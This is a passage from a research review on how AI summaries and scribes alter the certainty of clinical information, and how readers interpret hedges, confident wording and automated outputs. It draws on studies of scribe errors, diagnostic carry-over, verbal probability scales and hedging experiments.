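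Some of these changes would mislead a doctor more than others. The change to a recommendation is probably the most dangerous, but it was rare. With the plain request, each of the four older models made it in 3 to 6 of 200 summaries. A change from "did not increase" to "does not increase" may do no harm if the trial was good. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether a broader claim went beyond the text, not whether it was true.

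They also found that the broadened claims often carried hedges such as "suggests" or "may". A summary can therefore sound cautious and still overstate who a result applies to. "The drug may prevent falls in older people" is hedged, but the trial behind it might have included only women over 80.

*Generics in science communication* (2026) offers one possible reason why language models overgeneralise in summaries. The models gave generic scientific claims higher ratings than laypeople or experts did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science, while people disliked them. Nobody has yet shown that this preference causes the overgeneralisation.

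Peters and Chin-Yee suggest setting the temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of tokens, to zero. The odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable token, as a model does at a temperature of zero, made models distort certainty more, mostly by overstating it. Peters and Chin-Yee measured the scope of claims, while Belem and colleagues measured their certainty on different models, so a hospital can't assume that a single setting will protect both. Peters and Chin-Yee finished their tests in March 2025, and their rates may not hold for current models.

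### Plans and guesses in AI scribe notes

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts a note from what was said. People plan, guess and change their minds as they speak. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026 and collected 565 notes. In 57 of the consultations, real UK clinicians saw actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated US appointments, and the researchers wrote the other 40.

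A model searched every note twelve times, mostly for one type of error at a time, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Two models from different companies then checked each of those against the full transcript and note, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) contained at least one.

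The researchers graded 617 of the 618 findings for severity and rated 476 as errors that could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. Different searches sometimes found the same mistake, so the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. A patient record might have prevented some invented names and dates, but the scribes worked without one. Excluding those two kinds of error lowers the share of notes with a problem to 24.8%.

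In 46 findings across all three products, the note recorded a plan or an option as a completed act. The researchers graded 44 of them critical. In one consultation, reception still had to arrange an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but the note recorded it as performed that day. A later reader might look for a result that does not exist or assume that the heart had been checked. In another consultation, the clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescriptions. The 46 findings came from at most 15 consultations, so they are better evidence that the error occurs across products than of how often it occurs.

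Other errors made a finding appear to come from a more reliable source than it did. Two of the scribes recorded what patients said in ten telephone consultations as physical examination findings, although no examination was possible. One note recorded a temperature the patient had taken at home as a clinical measurement, and garbled it to 13.7°C. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy instead of leaving a gap. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

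Dates can become too exact or disappear. When a patient said that pain "started yesterday", one scribe counted back from the day the researchers ran the recording and wrote August 9, 2026. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) tested a cancer-care app's summaries with staff from Guy's and St Thomas' in London. Most ratings were favourable, but summaries that seemed out of date received some of the lowest, 2.5 to 3 out of 5, because they didn't show which period the data covered. These researchers, who work for the company behind the app, asked the staff about omissions and unsupported generalisations, but not whether the summaries preserved the certainty of the patient's data.

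The 31.3% figure from the scribe study depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. Fox and colleagues gave the same model a more lenient instruction for 115 of the notes, telling it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want to correct. It accepted 79.0% of the proposed errors, compared with 9.3% under the strict instruction. The share of notes with at least one error was 96.5% under the lenient instruction and 27.8% under the strict one.

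Hardening, which means presenting a plan or possibility as done or definite, is the error that strict review is most likely to undercount. Reviewers accepted only 4.5% of the possible hardening errors that the searches flagged in notes, the lowest rate for any category, compared with 32.2% of the flagged errors in doses and measurements. A dose is either right or wrong, but a reviewer can nearly always argue that a firm statement was a fair reading of what the doctor meant.

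Two clinicians checked small samples of the findings without knowing which had passed the strict standard. They upheld 32 of the 33 that had passed, but also judged all 13 rejected findings to be real errors. The samples are too small to tell whether the strict standard discards many real errors or clinicians tend to agree with whatever somebody flags. The researchers, who build evaluation tools commercially, had no clinician-written notes of the same consultations, so they can't say whether the scribes did worse than people would have. They also counted errors in drafts that no clinician had yet corrected.

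### Doubtful diagnoses that keep their hedge

Most of these results fit the claim that summaries remove doubt, but Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, found a case where the doubt remained and caused the problem. They study what they call diagnostic overcall, in which AI-written text lists a possible diagnosis that the record does not support. For example, a doctor might write "local recurrence unlikely" about a cancer only because the patient keeps asking. A model could treat the remark as evidence that doctors are actively considering a recurrence.

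The researchers sampled 300 hospital admissions and, for each, picked diagnoses that were not in the record. Some often accompany the patient's main illness, and others rarely do. Qwen3.8-27B rephrased a passage from one of the notes to make a control version of the record, then added a diagnosis to that passage as an unconfirmed possibility to make a second version. The two versions differed only in the added diagnosis. Gemma-4-26B-A4B read each version and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay.

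They counted a diagnosis as carried over only if it appeared in the summary of the edited record and not in the summary of the control:

$$\pi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i^{+}\,(1-m_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs. The value $m_i^{+}$ is 1 if the summary of edited record $i$ mentions the diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and $m_i$ is defined the same way for the control. A diagnosis that appears in both summaries adds nothing to the total, since the edit can't have caused it.

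The main model carried over 24.6% of the related diagnoses and 16.1% of the unrelated ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Not every admission yielded a usable pair. The rates rest on between 171 and 179 pairs for related conditions and between 243 and 252 for unrelated ones. Five other models gave a wide range of results:

| Model writing the summary | Related | Unrelated | Accuracy of its ordinary summaries (1–5) |
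|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (main) | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

The two models with the most accurate ordinary summaries carried over the most unsupported diagnoses, perhaps because a thorough summary includes more of what is in the record, including these diagnoses. Longer insertions also seemed to be carried over more often. When Nemotron wrote the insertions, adding about 6 words instead of Qwen's 16, the main model's carry-over rates fell to 10.2% and 8.3%.

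The summaries almost always kept the hedge. No model stated the diagnosis as confirmed in more than one pair (0.6%), and the main model never did so with Qwen's insertions. Du and colleagues found a much higher rate, with models making about two in five findings definite. However, Liu and colleagues had instructed every model to hedge a finding exactly as the notes did, while Du and colleagues' figure comes from prompts without such an instruction. The two teams also used different models, and Liu and colleagues tracked one planted diagnosis per record, while Du and colleagues tracked every finding they could label. Liu and colleagues did not run their test without the instruction, so how much of the difference it explains is unknown.

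Standard quality scores did not reflect the added diagnoses. Liu and colleagues compared summaries of edited and control records on word overlap with the clinician's own summary and on ratings for accuracy, coverage and overall usefulness. Of 70 comparisons, 2 showed a difference beyond the margin of error. Both differences were tiny, and chance would produce about that many. One extra clause hardly changes the score of a whole hospital summary, even if the patient gets a scan because of it.

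A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs. He judged only 14 of the added diagnoses to be overcalls and most of the others to be reasonable possibilities for the patient, so the experiment partly measured how often models repeat a sensible suggestion. Seven of the 14 overcalls had reached the summary, and he thought five of those were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's treatment. The team had deliberately chosen a sample in which half the diagnoses carried over, so seven out of 14 is not an estimate of how often overcalls reach summaries.

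Removing the hedge from a doubtful finding is therefore only one way a summary can go wrong. It can also keep the hedge but leave out the context a reader needs to judge the finding. Someone who reads "possible pulmonary embolism" in a discharge summary can see that the diagnosis is unconfirmed, but not that nothing in the rest of the record supported it. A summary can also omit the finding entirely, as happened in most of these pairs. That was a good result here because the diagnosis was unsupported, but it would be dangerous if a doctor had real grounds to suspect a clot.

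### Errors that pass from note to note

Clinicians and software write new notes partly from old ones, so when a summary changes how certain a claim sounds, later notes can repeat the change. Fox and colleagues cite an estimate by Wrenn and colleagues that duplication across successive hospital notes is already 54 to 78%. If three notes copy a guess from an earlier one, a reader may mistake it for four separate observations.

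In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues added AI-written summaries of earlier notes to the same hospital records and asked seven models to write the discharge section. When the added summaries made up a quarter of the record, all seven models wrote sections that overlapped less with the clinician's own summary than when the researchers had added copied human text of the same length, though only by 0.66 to 1.13 percentage points. The main model's summaries also grew longer and made about four more claims each, and the clinician's summary supported a smaller share of the claims. The share it contradicted barely changed, so many of the extra claims may have been true but unimportant.

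The cause was the content of the AI summaries, not their style. When Qwen reworded the copied human notes but kept their content, the overlap hardly changed. Liu and colleagues used records from before hospitals had AI documentation and tested only one round of additions.

Belem and colleagues tested several rounds of paraphrasing on single sentences. Claude 4.5 (H) raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences in the first round. When the researchers fed each output back in, the share reached 40% by the fifth version. In scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first rewrite.

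The same could happen in the care home if software builds the weekly report from the daily summaries. Once a daily summary has changed "maybe an infection" to "infection", the software can't include the "maybe" in the weekly report unless it also reads the carer's original note.

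## How readers judge certainty and why they stop checking

Even if the weekly report keeps the carer's "maybe", the nurse who reads it has to decide how likely "maybe" is. Psychologists studied how people interpret such words in medical advice, weather forecasts and intelligence reports long before chatbots existed.

### What "likely" means to different readers

One reader may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50%, and another at least 75%. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) gives this example and cites several reviews that found wide differences in how people interpret such words, although each person was fairly consistent over time. Other studies dispute that consistency, because context can change how someone reads a word.

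Budescu, Wallsten and colleagues therefore treat the meaning of a word as a range of probabilities with a peak, an approach that Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reviews. A membership function gives each probability a score from 0 (the word doesn't fit it) to 1 (the word fits it perfectly). Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, built a simple version by asking people for the lowest probability a word could mean ($a$), their best estimate ($b$) and the highest ($c$):

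$$\mu(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x-a}{b-a} & a \le x \le b \\[2ex] \dfrac{c-x}{c-b} & b < x \le c \\[1.5ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose two nurses each give the lowest, best-fitting and highest chance they would call "likely". One gives 50%, 70% and 90%, and the other gives 75%, 85% and 95%. A 70% chance scores 1 for the first nurse, meaning it is a perfect example of "likely", but 0 for the second because it is below that nurse's minimum.

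Some hedges are much vaguer than "likely". Teigen cites research in which people translated "not certain" into anything from 5% to 70%, so readers may also interpret a label such as "cause not confirmed" very differently. "Possible" does not appear on any of the three official scales he compares. He thinks it can still be useful on a list, where readers can see that it ranks between "unlikely" and "likely", but a nurse who reads it alone in a handover line can't make that comparison.

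Readers also have to guess why the writer hedged. According to the research Teigen reviews, doctors may say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, to soften the news. Patients often recognise the understatement, but those who take it literally are misled. A carer may write "maybe an infection" because she is unsure, or because she doesn't want to seem to be diagnosing. If software copies the "maybe", the nurse still has to guess which reason applies, and she can't hear the carer's tone of voice.

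Two hedges can also express the same probability but lead to different decisions. Teigen and Brun asked people whether they would advise a woman to try a new migraine treatment. Nearly all said they would when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain". Yet people took both phrases to mean a chance of about 30 to 35%. "Possible infection" and "infection not confirmed" might likewise lead a nurse to different decisions, since the first draws attention to the infection and the second to its absence. The choice of standard wording for the summaries may therefore influence treatment without changing any probability.

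### Official definitions and numbers

Some organisations try to fix the meaning of these words by publishing a table. Their tables do not agree with each other:

| Organisation | Meaning of "likely" |
|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | 55–80% |
| NATO | 60–90% |
| European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) | 66–90% |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 66–100% |

A table of definitions helps only if people read it. Wintle and colleagues showed 924 people eight statements from US intelligence reports and asked what probability the authors meant by words such as "likely" and "very unlikely". One group saw only the words. The other groups could click on a link to the official definitions, hover over the word to see its definition, or read the numbers in brackets beside it.

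| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Definition on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Numbers in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with the link clicked on it, and those who did used it for about two of the eight statements. If a hospital defines "possible" in a user guide, most staff will probably still read the word as they always have.

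The overlap figures understate how well readers did, because the researchers divided the range a person shared with the official definition by the total range the two covered. Someone who thinks "likely" means 60–70% agrees with the official 55–80%, but scores only 10/25, or 40%. Readers' best estimates are a fairer measure, though 18% of them still fell outside a range printed in the same sentence. The researchers asked only what the authors meant, so people in the brackets group could do well by copying the numbers. The experiment did not test whether they would make better decisions.

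Budescu and colleagues had earlier run similar studies with sentences from IPCC reports. In one, described by Wintle and colleagues, readers' best estimates matched the official meaning 21% of the time with words alone, 19% with access to a table and 30% with numbers in brackets. The IPCC's overlapping categories may explain part of the poor result, since "likely" means anything above 66% and so includes everything that counts as "very likely". EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* also notes that readers tended to take high probabilities as lower than intended and low ones as higher.

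Numbers remove much of this confusion, but they can look more scientific than they are. Budescu and Wallsten propose that an estimate should be only as precise as anyone's knowledge of the answer can be. "73% likely to be an infection" would suggest a measurement, when the basis is three nights of sensor data and a carer's guess. A range such as "60–80%" reflects the uncertainty better. Numbers also push readers less towards one decision. In the migraine experiment, 58% of people who saw only a numerical probability recommended the treatment, which was between the percentages for the groups that saw the two phrases. This is probably an advantage in a clinical summary, since the nurse is supposed to decide.

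### What readers infer from other answers, and from no label at all

Readers also interpret a hedge partly by how the same system usually phrases its replies. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I.*, tested this with a trivia game. Players saw a question and the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer. They could either rely on the system, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up later, which scored nothing.

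Fifty people played with two systems. One mixed moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's..." with very confident ones such as "I'm certain", and the other mixed the same moderate phrases with doubtful ones such as "it could be". Players relied on the confident phrases about 95% of the time and the doubtful ones about 10%. They relied on the moderate phrases roughly five percentage points more often when the system's other phrases were doubtful, evidently because they judged each phrase against the others that system used. If a care home replaced its software with a more cautious version, staff could therefore read "probable infection" as a stronger claim than before.

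These percentages overstate how much wording affects judgment, because the players had no other information. A nurse, by contrast, reads the whole claim and may know the resident. The points also had no effect on what players earned.

Zhou and colleagues left out unmarked statements such as "The answer is...", because earlier work had found that people rarely override them. This habit is sensible because people normally expect a speaker to give as much information as is useful, a rule of conversation that Teigen takes from the philosopher Paul Grice. If a climate scientist predicts warming of "at least 1.5 degrees", listeners expect a figure not far above 1.5, because a scientist who expected 4 degrees would have said so. Similarly, a nurse who reads "The resident has an infection" will assume that the writer would have mentioned any serious doubt.

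The nurse's inference usually works with a colleague who hedges when unsure. It fails with a system that leaves hedges out for other reasons. The five models tested by Sadi and colleagues left them out in three quarters of their wrong answers.

### Why assured text seems reliable

People tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Teigen cites Price and Stone (2004) for the finding that people see advisers who state high probabilities as more credible and more expert. This rule of thumb makes sense when people who know more are also more confident.

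The trivia game gives some direct evidence that people also apply the heuristic to AI. Both systems answered the same 30 geography questions, but players rated the confident one 3.35 out of 5 for competence and the doubtful one 2.45. Players were also more willing to work with the confident system again (74%, compared with 40% for the doubtful one).

In the same research, Zhou and colleagues also had a system begin some replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The greetings raised reliance by an average of only 1.7%. The researchers also grouped players by how much more competent they thought the greeting system was than a plain one, and found a correlation of 0.96 between that judgement and the change in reliance. This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because averaging people into groups hides most of the variation between individuals, and people who relied on a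 system more may have rated it as competent for that reason. Perceived competence and reliance clearly go together, but a friendly opening does not change either very much.

Readers also tend to be more satisfied with a reply when they think the AI is confident. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 599 US adults 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance. They had prepared the replies in advance with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every participant saw equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and most groups also saw two or four refusals. After each reply, participants rated how confident the AI seemed and how satisfied they were. The average correlation between the two ratings was 0.56. Across people it was weaker, at 0.38, and perceived confidence correlated only slightly with their overall opinion of the system (0.12).

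The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not vary how sure the answers sounded, so it does not show that sounding sure pleases users. Participants also thought the AI was about 10 points more confident, on a scale of 0 to 100, when its answer was right than when it was wrong. Some of them may have decided first whether an answer seemed correct and then assumed that the AI was confident about it. In that case, the correlation would arise at least partly because participants' opinions of an answer affected how confident they thought the AI was.

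The refusals provide firmer evidence, because the researchers controlled who saw them:

| Reply | Satisfaction (1–5) | Perceived accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.7–3.8 | 3.9–4.0 |
| Wrong answer | 3.0–3.1 | 3.1–3.2 |
| Refusal with a reason, 2 of 18 replies | 1.9 | not asked |
| Refusal with a reason, 4 of 18 replies | 1.4 | not asked |
| Refusal without a reason | 1.2 | not asked |

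Participants noticed that the wrong answers were less accurate, but still found them much more satisfying than "I'm unable to answer that question." This does not mean they knowingly preferred falsehoods, since a rating of about 3 out of 5 suggests they were unsure, and an answer that might be right is more useful than none. But a company that trained its models on such ratings would be rewarding guesses. This fits the earlier suggestion that human raters push models towards assured wording, although refusing to answer is a much blunter form of caution than saying "probably".

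Nahar and colleagues found that participants rated a system's answers as no more accurate when it sometimes refused to answer than when it never refused. The researchers had wondered whether refusals would make a system seem more careful when it did answer, and they take this result as a sign that users don't automatically recognise caution as good judgement. But the participants were right not to rate these answers higher, because the experiment was designed so that half of the answers given were wrong in every group. It is still unknown whether people would notice if refusals did make a system's remaining answers more accurate.

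### Fluency, detail and citations

Fluent writing may also hide mistakes. In *Black Box Warning*, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 for a plan to treat a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. Two recommendations in its neat, detailed list were dangerous. One was to start HIV drugs early, which a randomised trial had found to increase deaths in these patients. GPT-4 then assessed the plan as "comprehensive and well-informed". When the doctors asked for references, it cited World Health Organization guidelines to support starting the drugs early, although those guidelines strongly advise against it.

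The doctors argue that non-specialists could easily miss such errors because the text is so fluent and authoritative. Their example shows that polished text can be badly wrong, but they didn't test it on any readers. It also dates from 2023, so it doesn't show how often current models make such mistakes.

There is better evidence that detail affects credibility. In an early study by Teigen, people found a precise estimate more believable than a wider one that contained it, even though the wider one is at least as likely to be true. If a patient's pain started on August 9, for example, it also started in August. However, when Teigen asked another group which estimate made them more sceptical, they also chose the precise one. People trust a range more than a single figure in weather and climate forecasts, where they don't expect precision. Detail therefore seems to add credibility mainly where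 exact knowledge is plausible, as it is in medical notes. This makes an invented date or temperature in an AI scribe's note harder to doubt.

Citations should make text easier to check, but they help only if someone opens them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers submitted fictitious cases generated by an AI system, although anyone could have tried to look the cases up. A US federal court sanctioned the lawyers.

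In everyday conversations, though, Biswas and Lin found that users were more likely to question or dispute an answer when it invoked research or experts, and also when it included a link. With a link, the ratio of requests for evidence to plain acceptance was 1.73 times as high as without one, and the ratio of disputes to plain acceptance was 1.86 times as high. Users may have followed the links and found problems, or chatbots may supply more links on contentious topics, but the records don't show which. Biswas and Lin also cite experiments suggesting that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can raise trust even when they support the claim poorly. The effect of a citation probably depends on whether the reader follows it.

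### When confidence backfires

People penalise a confident source once they learn that it was wrong. Teigen cites work by Sah and colleagues in which sounding confident backfired when people received feedback on accuracy. The damage may last. Zhou and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which an overconfident system led people to rely on it wrongly later, even after its stated confidence matched its accuracy. Overconfidence can therefore lead people to rely on a system too little as well as too much.

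This correction depends on the reader finding out about the error. If a chatbot gives the wrong capital of Estonia in a quiz, the player soon knows. But suppose the care-home summary says "The resident has an infection", the nurse arranges antibiotics, and the resident sleeps normally a week later. The antibiotics may have cured an infection, or the resident may have got used to the new medicine that was keeping her awake. The summary looks right in both cases, so the nurse has no reason to trust it less next time.

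### Attention and effort

Confidence helps explain why a reader believes a statement, but not why she fails to look at evidence she already has. The main reason for that is effort. Schwartz and colleagues describe automation bias as the easiest mental path, since accepting an output takes less work than judging it. They quote Skitka and colleagues, who argued from aviation research that automated cues reduce effort because people search for less information and think less thoroughly about what they have. A nurse might not take the resident's temperature at all, or she might take it, find it normal and still give the reading too little weight. A link to the carer's original note would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

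Attention is limited too, and Skitka's flight simulator study shows how an aid can redirect it. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to announce than students without it. The most natural explanation is that they left the gauges to the aid and concentrated on the joystick task. Workload alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had the same tasks, and neither can too much trust, because the students underestimated the aid's reliability. A nurse with twenty residents has a similar reason to leave the sleep data to the summary.

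If effort matters, people should check more when checking is easy or the answer is important to them. The conversations that Biswas and Lin studied are roughly consistent with this. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers in which they engaged with a checkable claim. In the tenth of longer conversations with the most questioning and disputing, users did so in at least 70.6% of these exchanges. Such conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help, 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, and 5.2% of those about writing. Technical conversations may come first because someone who asks for help with a program can run it and see whether it fails, but the study did not measure how hard each answer was to check.

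Features of an answer, such as hedges and links, were poor predictors of whether the user would accept, question or dispute it. A statistical model that used only these features had an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A model that used the topic, the user's purpose and the point reached in the conversation did slightly better, at 0.59. In technical conversations, users questioned hedged answers slightly more often than unhedged ones and disputed them somewhat less often. A hedge may lead a user to ask "are you sure?" instead of saying "that's wrong", but this correlation doesn't show that hedging caused the difference.

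Users may have checked claims from the other 71.3% of answers elsewhere. A language model sorted the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about 90% of the cases it labelled as questions or disputes, but nobody measured how many it missed. Users had chosen to share many of the conversations publicly, so those conversations may be unusual.

### When skipping a check makes sense

Suppose a check costs time $c$, a summary is wrong with probability $p$, the check catches an error with probability $d$, and an uncaught error causes a loss $L$. Checking is worthwhile when

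$$p \, d \, L > c$$

In this invented example, a nurse reads 2,000 summaries a year, and 1% of them are wrong. Checking a summary takes two minutes and catches 80% of the errors. The nurse later spends an average of one hour on each uncaught error, making phone calls and correcting notes. One error in 40 also sends a resident to hospital unnecessarily, and the care company values this harm at 200 hours of staff time.

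| | One nurse, counting only her own time | 1,000 nurses, counting residents too |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries a year | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Time spent checking | 67 hours | 67,000 hours |
| Errors caught | 16 | 16,000 |
| Hospital stays avoided | not counted | 400 |
| Loss avoided | 16 hours | 96,000 hours |

Checking everything takes the nurse 67 hours and saves 16, so it adds to the nurse's workload. It is still worth doing for the company and its residents, because skipping the checks leads to 400 avoidable hospital stays a year.

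Counting the effect on residents reverses the answer, even for a single nurse. Nurses care about residents, but each check takes two minutes, and a nurse's checks would prevent a hospital stay only once in two and a half years. She would rarely see what her checking achieved.

The result depends as much on how long each check takes as on the error rate. If only 0.5% of the summaries were wrong, checking all of them would not be worthwhile even with the residents included, and staff would do better to check only the riskiest ones. If the summary linked to the original note and a check took 20 seconds, the nurse would spend about 11 hours a year checking and save 16, so checking would be worthwhile even counting only her own time. This assumes that the quick check caught as many errors as the slow one.

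### Trust built on a run of correct outputs

The nurse doesn't know that 1% of the summaries are wrong. She has to estimate it from experience, and a short run of good summaries is weak evidence. If software is wrong once in every 20 summaries, and the errors are independent, the chance of 30 correct ones in a row is

$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$$

About one nurse in five would see no errors in her first 30 summaries and could reasonably come to think the software is dependable. Nahar and colleagues cite research suggesting that a history of successes can also make people more tolerant of later mistakes.

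Biswas and Lin found tentative evidence that catching one mistake may restore the habit of checking only slightly. Users who had just disputed an answer were 24.6 percentage points more likely to dispute the next one than users who had just accepted an answer. But when the researchers shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, a gap of 18.3 points remained. Most of the difference therefore arose because some conversations contained many disputes throughout, and only about 6 points came from the order of replies. However, a dispute is not always a caught mistake, and the records don't track users across conversations, where long-term trust would develop.

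Readers learn even less from experience once they start skipping checks. Suppose the nurse in the example checks one summary in ten. Of her 2,000 summaries that year, 20 are wrong, but she checks only about two of those and may miss the error in one. If she assumes every summary she didn't check was correct, she will believe the software made one or two mistakes all year.

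## Experiments on hedged and unhedged AI answers

A hedge could interrupt this habit by giving the nurse a reason to check a particular summary. To test this, several research teams have shown people the same AI answers with and without hedges.

### Hedges on medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory. Three groups saw answers, with links to sources, from a fictional "AI system A", and a fourth group had no AI. All four groups could search the web. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers chose the questions so that four of its answers were right and four were wrong.

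One group saw no hedges. In the other two, half of the answers were hedged, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was wrong.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
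| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Reported a web search of their own | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |

These figures are estimates from statistical models that allow for differences between people and questions, so they don't always add up exactly. The 58.4% for the group without AI is a baseline, since people often reach the same answer on their own.

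First-person hedges lowered agreement and raised accuracy, and both differences from the group without hedges were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges produced smaller differences in the same directions, which could be due to chance.

The people without AI were the most accurate and the fastest. That says more about the test than about AI, because the system was wrong half the time. On the four questions it got right, people who saw its unhedged answers were right 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% of those without it. On the four it got wrong, the figures were 33.0% and 64.7%. If the system's answers were right with probability $q$, and people went on accepting them at the same rates, access to it would improve accuracy when

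$$q\,(88.5-77.9) > (1-q)\,(64.7-33.0), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > 0.75$$

On these figures, an unhedged assistant must answer correctly about three-quarters of the time to beat a web search. Many current systems would meet that threshold on ordinary questions, and the main risk would then be the minority of answers that are wrong.

The first-person hedges also reduced willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91, although ratings of its competence and honesty barely changed (3.90 and 3.86). One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal". A company that added such hedges might therefore make its users more accurate but lose some of them to a competitor whose product sounds more certain.

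Several features of the study warrant caution about the size of these effects. The participants were online workers answering questions about other people's health, and the researchers excluded 38% of the completed responses under rules they had set in advance. The hedges also replaced the "Yes" or "No" that opened each unhedged answer. Some of the effect may come from losing that word, and a hedge in the middle of a paragraph might have a smaller effect.

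### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person wording has the stronger effect. Their second analysis makes this less clear. It compares the hedged and unhedged answers that the same group of people saw:

| | First-person group: unhedged | First-person group: hedged | Impersonal group: unhedged | Impersonal group: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 79.5% | 73.4% | 84.7% | 70.9% |
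| Right, when the AI was right | 92.2% | 89.2% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% | 32.8% | 48.0% |
| Said they used the AI's answer | 73.2% | 57.4% | 79.7% | 62.9% |
| Reported a web search of their own | 23.0% | 34.1% | 19.2% | 26.9% |
| Minutes per question | 2.00 | 2.19 | 1.84 | 2.23 |

The impersonal hedge looks stronger by this measure. It cut agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, a statistically significant drop of 13.8 points. The first-person hedge cut it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop of 6.1 points that could be due to chance.

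The two analyses disagree because of the unhedged answers. The first-person group agreed with those less often than the impersonal group did and agreed with the hedged answers slightly more often, so its lower overall agreement came entirely from the unhedged answers. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy was also present on unhedged answers. The first-person group was right on 73.6% of the unhedged questions and 75.7% of the hedged ones, compared with 63.9% for people who never saw a hedge.

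One explanation is that "I'm not sure" suggests a weakness in the system, and so a reason to doubt everything it produces, while "it's unclear" suggests that one question is difficult. Participants' written answers afterwards give this some support. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed its own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group, though these percentages represent only about 19 and 7 people.

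It is also possible that the two kinds of hedge work equally well and the groups differed by chance. When the researchers compared the hedges directly, they found no significant difference in agreement, confidence or accuracy, only in willingness to use the system (2.91 and 3.36). The experiment supports the claim that first-person hedges differ from no hedges and impersonal ones don't, but not the much stronger claim that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones.

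For the care home, I don't expect choosing between "I'm not sure" and "cause unclear" to affect accuracy much. If the aim is for nurses to doubt one finding without doubting the whole summary, impersonal wording such as "cause unclear" looks slightly better, and it did not discourage people from using the system.

Hedges did prompt some checking, but how much is hard to tell. People reported more web searches after a first-person hedge, and spent longer on a question after an impersonal one. In the first-person group, they did not click links more often under hedged answers (9.9%) than under unhedged ones (14.3%), and the difference could be chance. Reports of checking are also likely to be too high. In the raw data, people said they had based 64% to 72% of their answers on reading the linked sources, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%, so some had evidently read only the titles.

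### Wording and length

Kim and colleagues' hedges were unrelated to the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had measurements of model confidence, so they could test the effect of matching the wording to it. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with an AI answer and an explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Some questions were multiple-choice, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others were short trivia questions, answered by GPT-4o mini.

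With the models' default explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones:

| | AUC of model confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

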